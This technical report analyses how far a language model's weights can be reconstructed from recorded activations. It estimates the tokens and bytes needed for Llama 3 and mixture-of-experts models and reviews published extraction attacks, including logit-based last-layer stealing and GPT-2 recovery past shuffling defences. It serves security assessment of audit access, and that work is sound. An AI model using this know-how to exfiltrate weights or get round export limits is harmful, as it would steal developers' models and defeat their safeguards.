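An auditor who sees only the attention patterns, and not the residual stream, knows neither the vectors nor the query-key matrix that produced them, and so can't determine any of the weight matrices. The value, output and feed-forward matrices affect the patterns only indirectly, and only in later blocks.

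### Feed-forward values before and after the non-linear function

The values before the non-linear function are the outputs of the first feed-forward layer, so the auditor can regress them on the residual stream to get that layer's weights. The auditor can then apply the function to the same values to get the inputs to the second layer.

After ReLU, a zero shows only that the original value was zero or negative. The record (2, 0) in the worked example therefore gives an equation for the first neuron but only an inequality for the second. An auditor can fit each neuron using just the tokens on which it is positive. A neuron that is positive on one token in twenty needs about twenty times as many tokens as one that is always positive.

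Smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, dip slightly below zero before rising, so a negative output can come from two inputs, while a positive output comes from only one. Sarangi and colleagues' theorem excludes these functions because they are not one-to-one, but an auditor can again get around this by using only the positive values.

In a gated network, the last matrix receives the product of a gate and the value it scales. If the records contain both factors, the auditor can solve for the matrix that produces each one by regression. If they contain only the product, the auditor has to fit two sets of incoming weights together for each neuron, which is 8,192 unknowns per neuron in a model of width 4,096. This problem is non-linear but fairly small, because each neuron can be fitted separately.

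### The residual stream at every layer

Readings of the stream before and after each half of a block show what goes into that half and what comes out, but not what happens inside. For a ReLU feed-forward network, the auditor knows the normalised input *n* and the output *z* in

*z* = ReLU(*nW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂

and has to find both matrices without seeing the values between them. Least squares can't solve this. When two sets of weights both fit the records of a linear layer exactly, their average does too. Here, it may not. Swapping the two neurons in the worked example gives a second exact fit, but averaging the two fits gives a pair of identical neurons that turn (1.4, 0.2) into (2.6, 1) instead of (1, −1).

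The auditor therefore has to train a copy, starting from a guess and improving it step by step. Training can stop at weights that fit imperfectly but that no small change improves. If the stream is visible only between blocks, the auditor also has to fit attention and the feed-forward network together.

For attention, exact methods exist in theory for an observer who can input any vectors. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies one head that returns a single number. A single input vector gets an attention weight of 1, so the output is a linear function of that vector and reveals the combined value and output weights. With two vectors, the attention weights depend only on the difference between their scores. The observer can calculate that difference from the output, which gives a linear equation for the query-key product. The number of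 queries needed grows with the square of the width.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends this to several heads when the observer sees only the sum of their outputs. The observer places one vector next to *m* copies of another and varies *m*. Each head's contribution changes with *m* in its own way, which lets the observer separate the heads. For 32 heads and a width of 4,096, the method needs about 2.1 billion queries, each returning one number. Small errors in the outputs cause proportional errors in the recovered weights, but the constant of proportionality depends on the model and can be arbitrarily large, as an example with two heads shows.

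An observer who records more activations needs fewer queries. Sarangi and colleagues prove that about 266,000 suitable input sequences determine the function of a stack of attention layers of that size if the observer records every layer's full output. Their stack has no feed-forward networks or normalisation.

An auditor with read-only access can't feed arbitrary vectors into a middle layer, but the single-vector method still partly works. The first token attends only to itself, so regressing the attention output on the attention input at that position gives the sum, over all heads, of each value matrix times its output matrix. In the first block, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens provides plenty of different inputs. In later blocks, the huge entries in the first token's vector probably make the normalised inputs nearly identical for different tokens, so the estimate is poor.

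The feed-forward network is harder to reconstruct. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that efficient methods for ReLU networks with one hidden layer mostly guarantee only an approximate match on a particular distribution of inputs, unless the weights meet extra conditions. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of outputs can uniquely determine every ReLU network, because three neurons can form a narrow spike that is zero at every recorded input.

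Sarangi and colleagues also show that, with enough random inputs, any ReLU network that fits the records will probably approximate the original closely, on average over inputs from the same distribution. Their bound on the number of inputs needed grows slightly faster than the number of parameters. If only the final outputs are available, the bound also grows with the number of layers.

Exact methods for ReLU networks search for inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) used such a method to recover almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons from their outputs alone. Earlier attacks had rarely got past the third layer. But the method relies on 64-bit arithmetic and freely chosen inputs. An auditor recording a language model's activations typically gets 16-bit values from feed-forward networks with thousands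 of neurons each, and controls only the prompt.

### Training a copy to match hidden states

Engineers already train replacement parts on a model's hidden states, usually to make the model cheaper to run. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen et al., 2024) replaced parts of Llama-3.1-70B with smaller ones. It trained each replacement block separately to match the original block's outputs when given the same inputs. About a billion tokens were enough to recover much of the model's performance.

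A block trained separately learns from the original's activations, but in the finished copy it receives slightly wrong ones from the block before it, and the errors can build up. Bercovich and colleagues therefore trained the whole assembled model in a second stage. The resulting 51-billion-parameter model kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy and needed at most 45 billion training tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for the original.

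The replacement parts in *Puzzle* started from the original's weights, which an auditor wouldn't have. In *Attention Editing*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked in conditions closer to an auditor's. They replaced the attention layers of two Qwen3 models with layers of different designs and started nearly all the new attention weights from random values. They first trained each new layer to match the original's attention outputs, using 2 billion tokens, then trained the assembled model to match the original's next-token probabilities, using 6 billion. The table shows the smaller model's results on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and Chinese exam questions (C-Eval).

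| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| New attention, mostly limited to nearby tokens | 73.3% | 94.3% | 78.9% |
| New attention with compressed keys and values | 71.8% | 95.0% | 79.2% |

The hidden states helped substantially, because training on output probabilities from the start stalled. They also let training use only 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen3.

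However, Cheng and colleagues kept the original feed-forward networks and attention output matrices, the parts for which theory gives the weakest guarantees. They suggest that the feed-forward networks store most of the model's knowledge, which would explain why replacing attention did so little damage. The experiment suggests that someone could replace attention layers using the stream, but it doesn't show that they could rebuild a whole model that way.

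### Equivalent copies

Even a perfect fit to the stream leaves some of the original weights undetermined, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward network doesn't change the output if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that the neurons in each feed-forward network can be reordered independently of those in the others. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that in the gated networks of Llama-style models, the same rescaling works between the matrix that computes the values that the gate multiplies and the matrix that writes the result back.

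Attention heads allow similar changes. Doubling the query weights in the worked example to (1.2, 1) and halving the key weights to (0.25, −0.25) leaves every attention score the same. Doubling the value weights and halving the output weights leaves the head's output the same. When queries and keys have more than one entry, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose also preserves the scores. Reordering the heads doesn't change the model's output either.

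For a head with 128 entries per query, the choice of this matrix leaves 16,384 numbers free in the query and key weights. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that RoPE reduces these to 128 free numbers, one rotation and one scale for each pair of entries. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom because RoPE doesn't act on them. In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all the heads in such a group must share the same change to their values.

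The model still works after these changes. *Your Query Is My Key* (Wang and Wang, 2026) lists all such symmetries for standard transformers, with and without RoPE, and reports that applying them preserved the outputs to machine precision. For someone who wants to run, study or steal the model, an equivalent copy is usually as good as the original.

The difference between the original weights and an equivalent copy can matter in a few cases. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that rescaling queries and keys changes the sizes of their gradients, so further training of an equivalent copy can proceed differently, and a ranking of heads by gradient size can change. An assessor comparing a reconstruction with the true weights should compare products such as *M*, or line up the neurons and heads first, because comparing the weights directly could make a functionally exact copy look like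 a failure. Rounding each estimate to the nearest stored value also fails, since a weight combined with a normalisation scale usually isn't one of the values the developer stored.

The choice of observation points determines how much ambiguity remains in the reconstructed weights. Recorded queries, keys and values determine the weights inside each head, and recorded feed-forward activations determine the order and scale of the neurons. Recording only the residual stream leaves both undetermined.

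### The first and last layers

Token embeddings are the easiest weights to obtain. The residual stream in a decoder-only transformer starts as the token's embedding (*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, 2026), so an auditor who sees the first vector can copy it without regression. Showing the model each token in the vocabulary once gives the whole embedding table, which has about 410 million numbers for 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

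Some older models, such as GPT-2, add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. An auditor can separate the two by recording the same token at several positions and several tokens at the same position, except for a constant vector that could be added to every embedding and subtracted from every position vector without changing the sums.

In some models, the embedding table also gives the weights of the last layer. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) notes that GPT-2 uses the same table for its input and output, while Mistral-7B has separate ones. For a model with separate tables, the auditor can recover the output table by regressing the scores for the next token, called logits, on the final normalised stream vector. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues show that adding the same vector to every token's output weights doesn't change any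 probability, so if the interface returns only probabilities, the regression can't determine that vector.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could recover much of a transformer's last layer from its logits, without seeing any activations. The attack works because the residual stream is much narrower than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, for example, calculates 32,000 logits per token from only 4,096 numbers, so all its logit vectors lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects more than 4,096 logit vectors can find the model's width by counting the singular values that are clearly above zero. The same singular value decomposition gives the unembedding matrix up to an invertible change of coordinates.

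Commercial interfaces didn't return all the logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token, and worked out all the logits relative to that token. They extracted the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

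The researchers told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, and an auditor who can record the final stream vector doesn't need it.

### What the last layer reveals about the one below

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) examines how much further an outsider could get after recovering the last layer. Normalisation gives all the final stream vectors the same length, which narrows the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation or reflection. In a toy model of width 64, Khilar recovered the last layer to machine precision, up to that rotation or reflection. Logits alone can't reveal which one it is, because applying any rotation or reflection to every stream vector and adjusting the last-layer matrix to match leaves the logits unchanged.

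A second toy model adds a feed-forward network with 32 neurons below the last layer. The network's first matrix has 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights, but the inputs to that matrix vary in only 8 of the 64 directions. How the matrix acts on the other 56 directions doesn't affect the output, which leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 weights undetermined. Khilar made a large change to these weights, and the logits stayed the same to machine precision. Even the number of neurons is uncertain, since adding two neurons that cancel each other out doesn't change the output.

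Khilar concludes that the attack stops at the last layer because the outputs don't contain the missing information, so no better method would recover it. This is true for someone who sees only logits. An auditor who records the input and output of the matrix itself would also see the number and order of the neurons, and could use regression to recover the 32 × 8 = 256 numbers that describe how the matrix acts on the 8 directions in use. The other 1,792 numbers would remain unknown because the matrix never receives inputs in the remaining directions.

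The figure of 87.5% of weights staying hidden follows from the choice of 8 directions out of 64, so it isn't an estimate for real models. Wang and colleagues found measurable variation in every direction of the stream in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so a layer that reads from the stream there has few or no weights hidden in this way.

### One layer, sparse features or probe scores

Reading the residual stream at a single middle layer reveals the combined result of all the earlier blocks but nothing about the later ones. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) shows that separating the contributions of stacked layers can be difficult. It proves that the output of a stack of single-head attention layers almost always determines each layer's score matrix in the coordinates of the original input, along with the combined value matrix.

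The proof assumes exact numbers, but the score matrices of deeper layers can have extremely small effects on the output. If the input vectors differ from one another by about 0.1, the first layer's score matrix affects the average output at a scale of about 10⁻², the second's at 10⁻⁶, the third's at 10⁻¹⁸ and the fourth's at 10⁻⁵⁴. Rounding to 16 bits would hide most of these effects. They should shrink much less in a real transformer, which has residual connections that carry the differences between tokens forward. Konda's stack has none. Recording every layer avoids the problem because the auditor sees each layer's effect directly.

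An auditor can still train a copy of the earlier blocks as a single function. Companies that sell text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages, give their customers similar data. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained their own models on vectors from commercial services and matched those services' search performance for less than $300. The copies didn't reproduce the original weights, and imitating a search tool is easier than imitating the hidden states of a large language model.

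Some interfaces return sparse features instead of the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, computes these features by approximating each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An auditor who has the dictionary can use the features to rebuild the vector approximately, so sharing the features and the dictionary is close to sharing the stream. Without the dictionary, the feature values don't directly reveal any weights.

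A linear probe returns a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, so each score reveals the stream vector's component along one direction. A few dozen probes reveal only a few dozen components. But if the auditor can choose the probes and see their scores for every token, 4,096 independent probes are enough to calculate the whole vector in a model of width 4,096. An interface that returns only the accuracy over many prompts reveals far less.

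The table assumes that the auditor knows the prompts and the model's architecture.

| Observation point | Weights it determines | Method | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output of every linear layer | All matrices and biases | One regression per layer | Directions that the inputs never use |
| Queries, keys and values, with the stream | Query, key and value matrices, and the output matrix if the attention output is visible | Regression | Feed-forward weights |
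| Attention patterns alone | None; with the stream, each head's query-key product | Regression on log ratios | Value, output and feed-forward matrices |
| Feed-forward values before the non-linear function, with the stream | First matrix (both in a gated network), and the last if the network's output is visible | Regression | Attention weights |
| Feed-forward values after the non-linear function, with the stream | The same | Regression on positive values; a small non-linear fit per neuron in gated networks | Attention weights, and neurons that are never positive |
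| Residual stream at every layer | Embeddings, and the unembedding matrix if logits are visible | Direct reading and regression; a trained copy for the blocks | The original weights inside each block |
| Residual stream at one layer | Embeddings at the first layer, or the unembedding matrix at the last if logits are visible | Direct reading or regression; a trained copy of the earlier blocks | Nearly all other weights |
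| Sparse features or probe scores only | None directly | Rebuilding the stream, given the dictionary or enough probes | Everything, unless the stream can be rebuilt |

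## How many tokens and bytes a full reconstruction needs

An assessor can use a model's published dimensions to calculate how much data a full reconstruction needs. The reconstruction requires a modest number of tokens and a large number of bytes, though some ordinary interpretability research exports far more data.

### Counting tokens

The rank condition requires at least as many tokens as the widest linear layer has inputs, plus one if the layer has a bias. In most transformers, the widest layer is the last matrix of the feed-forward network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Llama 3 70B: 80 blocks, a residual stream of 8,192 entries, 28,672 feed-forward neurons, and eight key-value heads of 128 entries each, for a total of 1,024 key entries and 1,024 value entries. The model's linear layers have no biases, so the minimum is 28,672 tokens. At the 3.94 characters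 per token that Meta reports for English, that is about 113,000 characters, or roughly 40 pages of text.

Reconstructing a deeper model doesn't take more tokens, because one pass produces the activations of every block. The same 40 pages are therefore enough for all 80 blocks. A cap on the number of prompts restricts an auditor even less than a cap on tokens, because a single prompt can be very long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes single prompts of more than 900,000 tokens.

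To protect a cloud model's weights, *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) lets each user observe fewer outputs than the layer has inputs, which is too few to determine the weights uniquely. A good estimate may still be possible, because with 8,191 independent records of a layer with 8,192 inputs, only one number per output is still unknown. Records also add up across requests, so the cap has to apply to the total.

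The minimum number of tokens isn't enough in practice, because a small sample understates how much the inputs vary in their weakest direction, and the regression magnifies noise in that direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan correct for this with the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory. If a layer's *d* inputs vary equally in all directions, the smallest spread in a sample of *n* tokens is about 1 − √(*d*/*n*) times the true spread. The table applies this correction to the feed-forward output matrix and includes the size of a complete recording, which is derived in the next part.

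| Tokens | Multiple of the minimum | Smallest measured spread, as a share of the true spread | Complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,672 | 1 | Close to zero | 0.5 TB |
| 57,344 | 2 | 29% | 1 TB |
| 114,688 | 4 | 50% | 2 TB |
| 286,720 | 10 | 68% | 5 TB |

Going from twice to four times the minimum number of tokens cuts the error in the weakest direction by a factor of about 2.4. The other six matrices in each block have 8,192 inputs each, so the token count in the first row is already 3.5 times their minimum.

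Real inputs are less even than this, and how uneven they are depends on the text. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compared sample texts for quantising LLaMA-3-8B. At layer 22, mathematics alone gave a condition number 2.3 times as high as Wikipedia text did, but at the last layer the order was reversed, with mathematics producing the more varied inputs. An auditor who mixes several kinds of text is therefore less likely to need a very large sample. Matching the weights closely in the weakest directions could still take a million tokens (one long prompt), as in the earlier estimate for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

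### Counting bytes

Each block of the example model has seven matrices.

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 | 8,192 | 67 |
| Key | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Value | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Attention output | 8,192 | 8,192 | 67 |
| Feed-forward gate | 8,192 | 28,672 | 235 |
| Feed-forward value | 8,192 | 28,672 | 235 |
| Feed-forward output | 28,672 | 8,192 | 235 |
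| Total | | 83,968 | 856 |

Over 80 blocks, that makes 68.5 billion weights, or 137 GB at 16 bits each.

Every recorded output number gives one equation. A layer with *d* inputs and *m* outputs has *d* × *m* weights, and each token supplies *m* equations, so *d* tokens supply just enough. Across all layers, an auditor who knows nothing about the weights in advance needs at least as many output numbers as there are weights. For this model that is 68.5 billion numbers, or 137 GB at 16 bits each.

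A realistic recording is larger because the auditor also needs the inputs. For each block, the log has to contain:

- the inputs to attention and to the feed-forward network (2 × 8,192 numbers)
- the queries, keys and values (8,192 + 2 × 1,024)
- the input and output of the attention output matrix (2 × 8,192)
- the gates and the values they scale, before the non-linear function (2 × 28,672)
- the output of the feed-forward network (8,192)

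The auditor can calculate the input to each block's last matrix from the gates and values, so it doesn't need to be recorded. The remaining activations come to 108,544 numbers per block, or 17.4 MB per token for all 80 blocks. For 28,672 tokens, that is 498 GB, or 6.2 GB per block. The embedding and unembedding tables add about 2 GB each.

For a Llama-style model with *L* blocks, stream width *d*, feed-forward width *f* and key width *k*, the general formula at 16 bits is

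bytes = 2 × *L* × (6*d* + 2*k* + 2*f*) × number of tokens

It assumes that the queries are as wide as the stream, as they are in all three Llama 3 models.

| Model | Weights in blocks | Size at 16 bits | Minimum tokens | Complete recording | One block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 billion | 14 GB | 14,336 | 51 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 billion | 137 GB | 28,672 | 498 GB | 6.2 GB |
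| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 803 GB | 53,248 | 2.8 TB | 22 GB |

In each case the recording is about three and a half times the size of the weights. An assessor can use this ratio as a quick first estimate for models of this type, but not as a safe lower limit, because only the feed-forward output matrix needs all 28,672 tokens. If the recording covers the other six matrices for only 8,192 tokens, the total for the 70B model falls to 263 GB. An auditor who has solved the early blocks can also calculate the inputs to later blocks from the prompts. This brings the total closer to 137 GB, but errors in the early blocks then carry over to the later ones.

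A more general limit applies to any method the auditor uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model answers, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have taken more than 10 GB of information. Counting equations shows how many numbers regression needs when the weights could be anything. If the weights are compressible or partly known, a full reconstruction needs less than 137 GB of information, but the byte limit still applies.

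### What legitimate research exports

Suppose an auditor asks for a million residual stream vectors from one layer of the 70B model to train a probe. Each vector has 8,192 entries of two bytes, so the export is 16.4 GB. With complete observation, the same amount of data would be enough to reconstruct two or three of the model's 80 blocks, and 31 exports of that size would be enough for the whole model.

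Many probes need less data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained single-layer probes on 10 to 590 conversations of at most 1,024 tokens each. Probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best score with 80 conversations, while probes for instruction following needed 350 or more. The table shows how much data these and other projects would involve with vectors as wide as the 70B model's.

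| Use | Vectors | Size at width 8,192, 16 bits | Blocks that a complete recording of this size would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 80 conversations | Up to 82,000 | 1.3 GB | Less than one |
| Probe, 590 conversations | Up to 604,000 | 9.9 GB | One or two |
| One long prompt | About 1 million | 16 GB | Two or three |
| Model trained to describe activations | 4 million | 66 GB | About ten |
| Sparse autoencoder | 4 billion | 66 TB | All 80, more than 130 times over |

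The fourth row uses the number of text activations in the main training set of *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), which trains a model to turn an activation back into the text that produced it. The last row uses the smallest training set in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which trained sparse autoencoders at every layer of two open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* saved about 20 pebibytes of activations in total, about 45,000 times the size of the complete recording of Llama 3 70B.

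Despite that volume, regression on their data would leave most of the weights undetermined. They recorded three points per layer: the input to the attention output matrix, the output of the feed-forward network and the residual stream after it. They did not record queries, keys or the activations inside the feed-forward network. A million stream vectors from a single layer reveal even less. A byte limit loose enough for large interpretability projects therefore can't prevent a reconstruction by itself, but the same number of bytes may be harmless if they all come from one observation point. The assessor has to know both the total size of the export and which values it contains.

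Large requests for activations are sometimes avoidable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. A probe with a better design, trained only on short prompts, had an error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long ones.

The size of a text log is a poor measure of how much activation data an auditor has taken. *Llama Scope* (2024) notes that a token of text takes 2 bytes, while a single residual stream vector in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8,000. A complete recording of the 70B model's activations takes 17 million bytes per token.

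### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models replace the feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, in which a router selects a few of many smaller networks for each token. An expert produces activations only for the tokens routed to it, so recovering its weights takes more tokens.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 671-billion-parameter model in which most layers have one shared expert that is always active and 256 routed experts, eight of which process each token. An evenly used routed expert therefore receives one token in 32. Each expert's input has 7,168 entries, so the minimum rises to 7,168 × 32 = 229,376 tokens. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) routes each token to six of 384 experts, so an evenly used expert receives one token in 64 and the minimum is 7,168 × 64 = 458,752 tokens.

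Routers don't distribute tokens evenly. *TopoEP* (2026) measured all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that a few experts received several times the average load while others received few tokens or none. In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) found that routed experts receiving less than half an even share made up 28.5% of the experts in OLMoE, 11.0% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 5.2% in Qwen1.5-MoE, averaged over ten datasets. An expert that receives half an even share doubles the number of tokens needed, and one that receives a hundredth of an even share raises DeepSeek-V3's minimum to 23 million tokens.

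Varied prompts partly make up for this, because an expert that is unused on one kind of text may be used often on another. Manzoni compared the 16 most used experts in each layer of OLMoE across datasets. For two programming datasets, 83% of the experts in either set were in both, but the overlap between one of those datasets and Wikipedia text was only 13%. An auditor may also not need every expert, since a copy without a rarely used one should behave like the original on most text.

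The number of bytes grows much less than the number of tokens, because the log only contains values for the experts that ran. Logging the inputs and outputs of DeepSeek-V3's active experts takes about 12.6 MB per token, or 2.9 TB for 229,376 tokens. All the model's experts together contain about 656 billion weights, which take 1.3 TB at 16 bits. The log is 2.2 times the size of these weights, a lower ratio than for the dense models.

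These figures assume that the interface returns each expert's output separately. If it returns only their combined output, the auditor has to solve for the last matrices of all 257 experts in a layer together. That problem has 257 × 2,048 = 526,336 inputs, so it needs at least that many tokens. This is slightly more than double the minimum with separate outputs, but it still fits in one long Gemini prompt.

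### Lower precision, compression and related models

An auditor may accept weights at less than 16-bit precision. Developers often run models at lower precision. For example, DeepSeek-V4 stores its routed experts in a 4-bit format. At 4 bits per weight, the blocks of Llama 3 70B take 34 GB instead of 137 GB.

Accepting 4-bit weights doesn't change the rank condition, so the minimum number of tokens stays the same, but it reduces the need for extra tokens. A simple format with 16 evenly spaced levels already changes weights by up to about a fifth of their typical size. In the earlier estimate for a layer with 4,096 inputs, 10,000 tokens reduced the error in the weakest direction to an eighth. Activations can also be recorded less precisely, at 8 bits, which would halve the 498 GB log but add distortion from rounding the inputs.

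Weights can shrink further if their holder retrains the model after compressing it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) describes compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about a sixteenth of its size with little loss of accuracy. At the same ratio, the blocks of the 70B model would take less than 9 GB. This figure applies if auditors can run their own code on the developer's servers and choose what it returns, because they could then run the regression there and compress the weights before sending them out. In that case, the assessor should compare the byte limit with the size of the compressed weights. Someone who receives only raw activations has to recover the weights before compressing them, so compression doesn't reduce the amount of data they need.

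Prior knowledge can lower the requirement further. If a company fine-tuned its model from a public one, an auditor can calculate the public model's outputs on the recorded inputs, subtract them from the recorded outputs and solve only for the difference in weights. That difference can contain little information. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) compressed the changes made by fine-tuning 80-fold for a 7B model and 133-fold for a 13B model without lowering average scores. At those ratios, the changes to a 70B model would take between 1 and 2 GB, less than the 6.2 GB for a complete recording of one block.

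The rank condition still applies to an exact solution, but a public starting point makes an incomplete recording much more useful. Ridge regression then pulls poorly measured weights towards the public model's values, which are already nearly right, instead of towards zero. An auditor could therefore get a working copy from fewer than 28,672 tokens. This only helps if the private model descends from the public one. If the two were trained separately, their weights differ even when they share an architecture, so subtracting the public model's outputs doesn't leave a small difference to solve for.

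## What published reconstructions from activations have recovered

Few researchers have tested whether a real language model's weights can be reconstructed from recorded activations. The largest model successfully copied this way is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the copy performed clearly worse than the original until the researchers trained it further. The evidence comes from research on encrypted inference and chip security, not from audits, but some encrypted systems give their customers almost the same records that an auditor with complete observation would have.

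### Why encrypted inference exposes activations

Suppose a hospital wants to run a company's model on patient records without showing the company the records, and the company doesn't want to hand over the weights. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they are encrypted, solves part of the problem. The hospital sends an encrypted vector, the company's server multiplies it by a weight matrix, and the hospital decrypts the result.

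Encrypted computation works well for linear layers, but functions such as softmax and ReLU are not made up of additions and multiplications. A fully encrypted system has to approximate them or run slow protocols in which the two sides exchange many messages. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-linear steps account for 75% to 90% of the total delay.

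Some systems make transformers run tens of times faster by letting the customer, or client, do the non-linear steps on unencrypted numbers. The client decrypts the output of a linear layer, applies the function, encrypts the result and returns it as the input to the next layer. The client therefore sees the input and output of every linear layer, which is all the data needed to recover the weights by regression. It records activations without altering them, so it is in the same position as an auditor who has read-only access and can export raw activations.

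### Query limits and random weights

Designers of these systems knew about the leak early on. Xie, Wu and Sun (2019), in *BAYHENN*, describe how GELU-Net, a 2018 system, had to limit the number of queries from each client. The rank condition means that a layer with 784 inputs and a bias can allow each client at most 784 queries, and clients can get around this limit by pooling their records. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* still relies on showing the client too few records to solve for the weights. It also removes debugging access and general equation-solving tools from the client's software.

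Xie and colleagues wanted to allow unlimited queries by making the weights uncertain. Their server stores a probability distribution for each weight, draws several sets of weights and runs the client's input through all of them. The client then averages the predictions. Every activation the client sees therefore comes from randomly altered weights. Xie and colleagues based their security argument on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers consider this problem hard and build encryption schemes on it.

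Wong, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Model with Error*, refuted the argument by showing that a client who follows the rules can recover all the parameters of a single-layer BAYHENN model. With more queries, or by breaking the rules, the client can recover a whole model "as good as" BAYHENN's own approximation of the original network. They concluded that the hardness of learning with errors doesn't guarantee that this kind of noise hides a model.

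The regression formula suggests why. Learning with errors is hard in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, so a small error can grow large during the solution. Activations are ordinary numbers, and independent errors in them average out. If the server draws a weight from a distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 draws is typically within 0.001 of 2. The client never learns which weights the server drew for a particular query, but the mean weights already make a good model.

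### Recovering GPT-2 from shuffled activations

Later systems shuffle the entries of each activation vector before showing it to the client, using a new random order for every query. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the client can apply it to the shuffled vector and the server can restore the order afterwards. A vector with 100 entries has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, which is too many to guess.

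Li and colleagues got around the shuffling by comparing vectors that were nearly identical before the server shuffled them. If one record contains (0.31, −1.20, 0.85) and another contains (0.8501, 0.3099, −1.2001), their entries can easily be matched by value. This matching put all the records from a layer into a common order. They then solved for the weights by least squares, leaving out the directions with the smallest singular values. Because the common order remains unknown, the recovered matrices form an equivalent copy of the original with their rows and columns in a different order.

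The tests used Pythia-70m, which has six blocks and about 70 million parameters, and GPT-2, which has twelve blocks. In the layers examined, at the default precision, the matching misplaced an average of at most four entries per vector, even in vectors of 3,072 entries. These mistakes did little damage because entries only changed places with others of nearly the same value.

The number of queries was 16 times the number of inputs to the widest layer, or 32,768 for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. (The paper prints 49,512, but 16 × 3,072 is 49,152.) Li and colleagues estimate the cost at less than one dollar per model, assuming OpenAI's 2025 prices and very short replies. An encrypted service would probably charge more because encrypted queries are much more expensive to run.

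According to the published summary, recovered weights differ from the originals by between 0.0001 and 0.01 in most cases, but the detailed results for each block include larger errors.

| Matrix | Difference per weight, Pythia-70m | Difference per weight, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 0.003 to 0.025 | 0.003 to 0.019 |
| Attention output | 0.0003 to 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| First feed-forward layer | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.007 to 0.034 |
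| Second feed-forward layer | 0.009 to 0.017 | 0.021 to 0.077 |

In GPT-2, the second feed-forward matrix has the largest errors and four times as many inputs as the other matrices. The importance of an error of 0.03 depends on how large the weights are and whether errors in thousands of weights add up or cancel out, so running the copy is a better test.

Li and colleagues did this by measuring perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

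| Perplexity | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The copies' scores before fine-tuning are the best evidence that the attack recovered the weights. The GPT-2 copy's perplexity was 47.92, more than double the original's 21.11 but far below the roughly 50,000 of a model that treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely. Even without fine-tuning, the copy would be very useful to someone who wanted to study GPT-2 or train a similar model.

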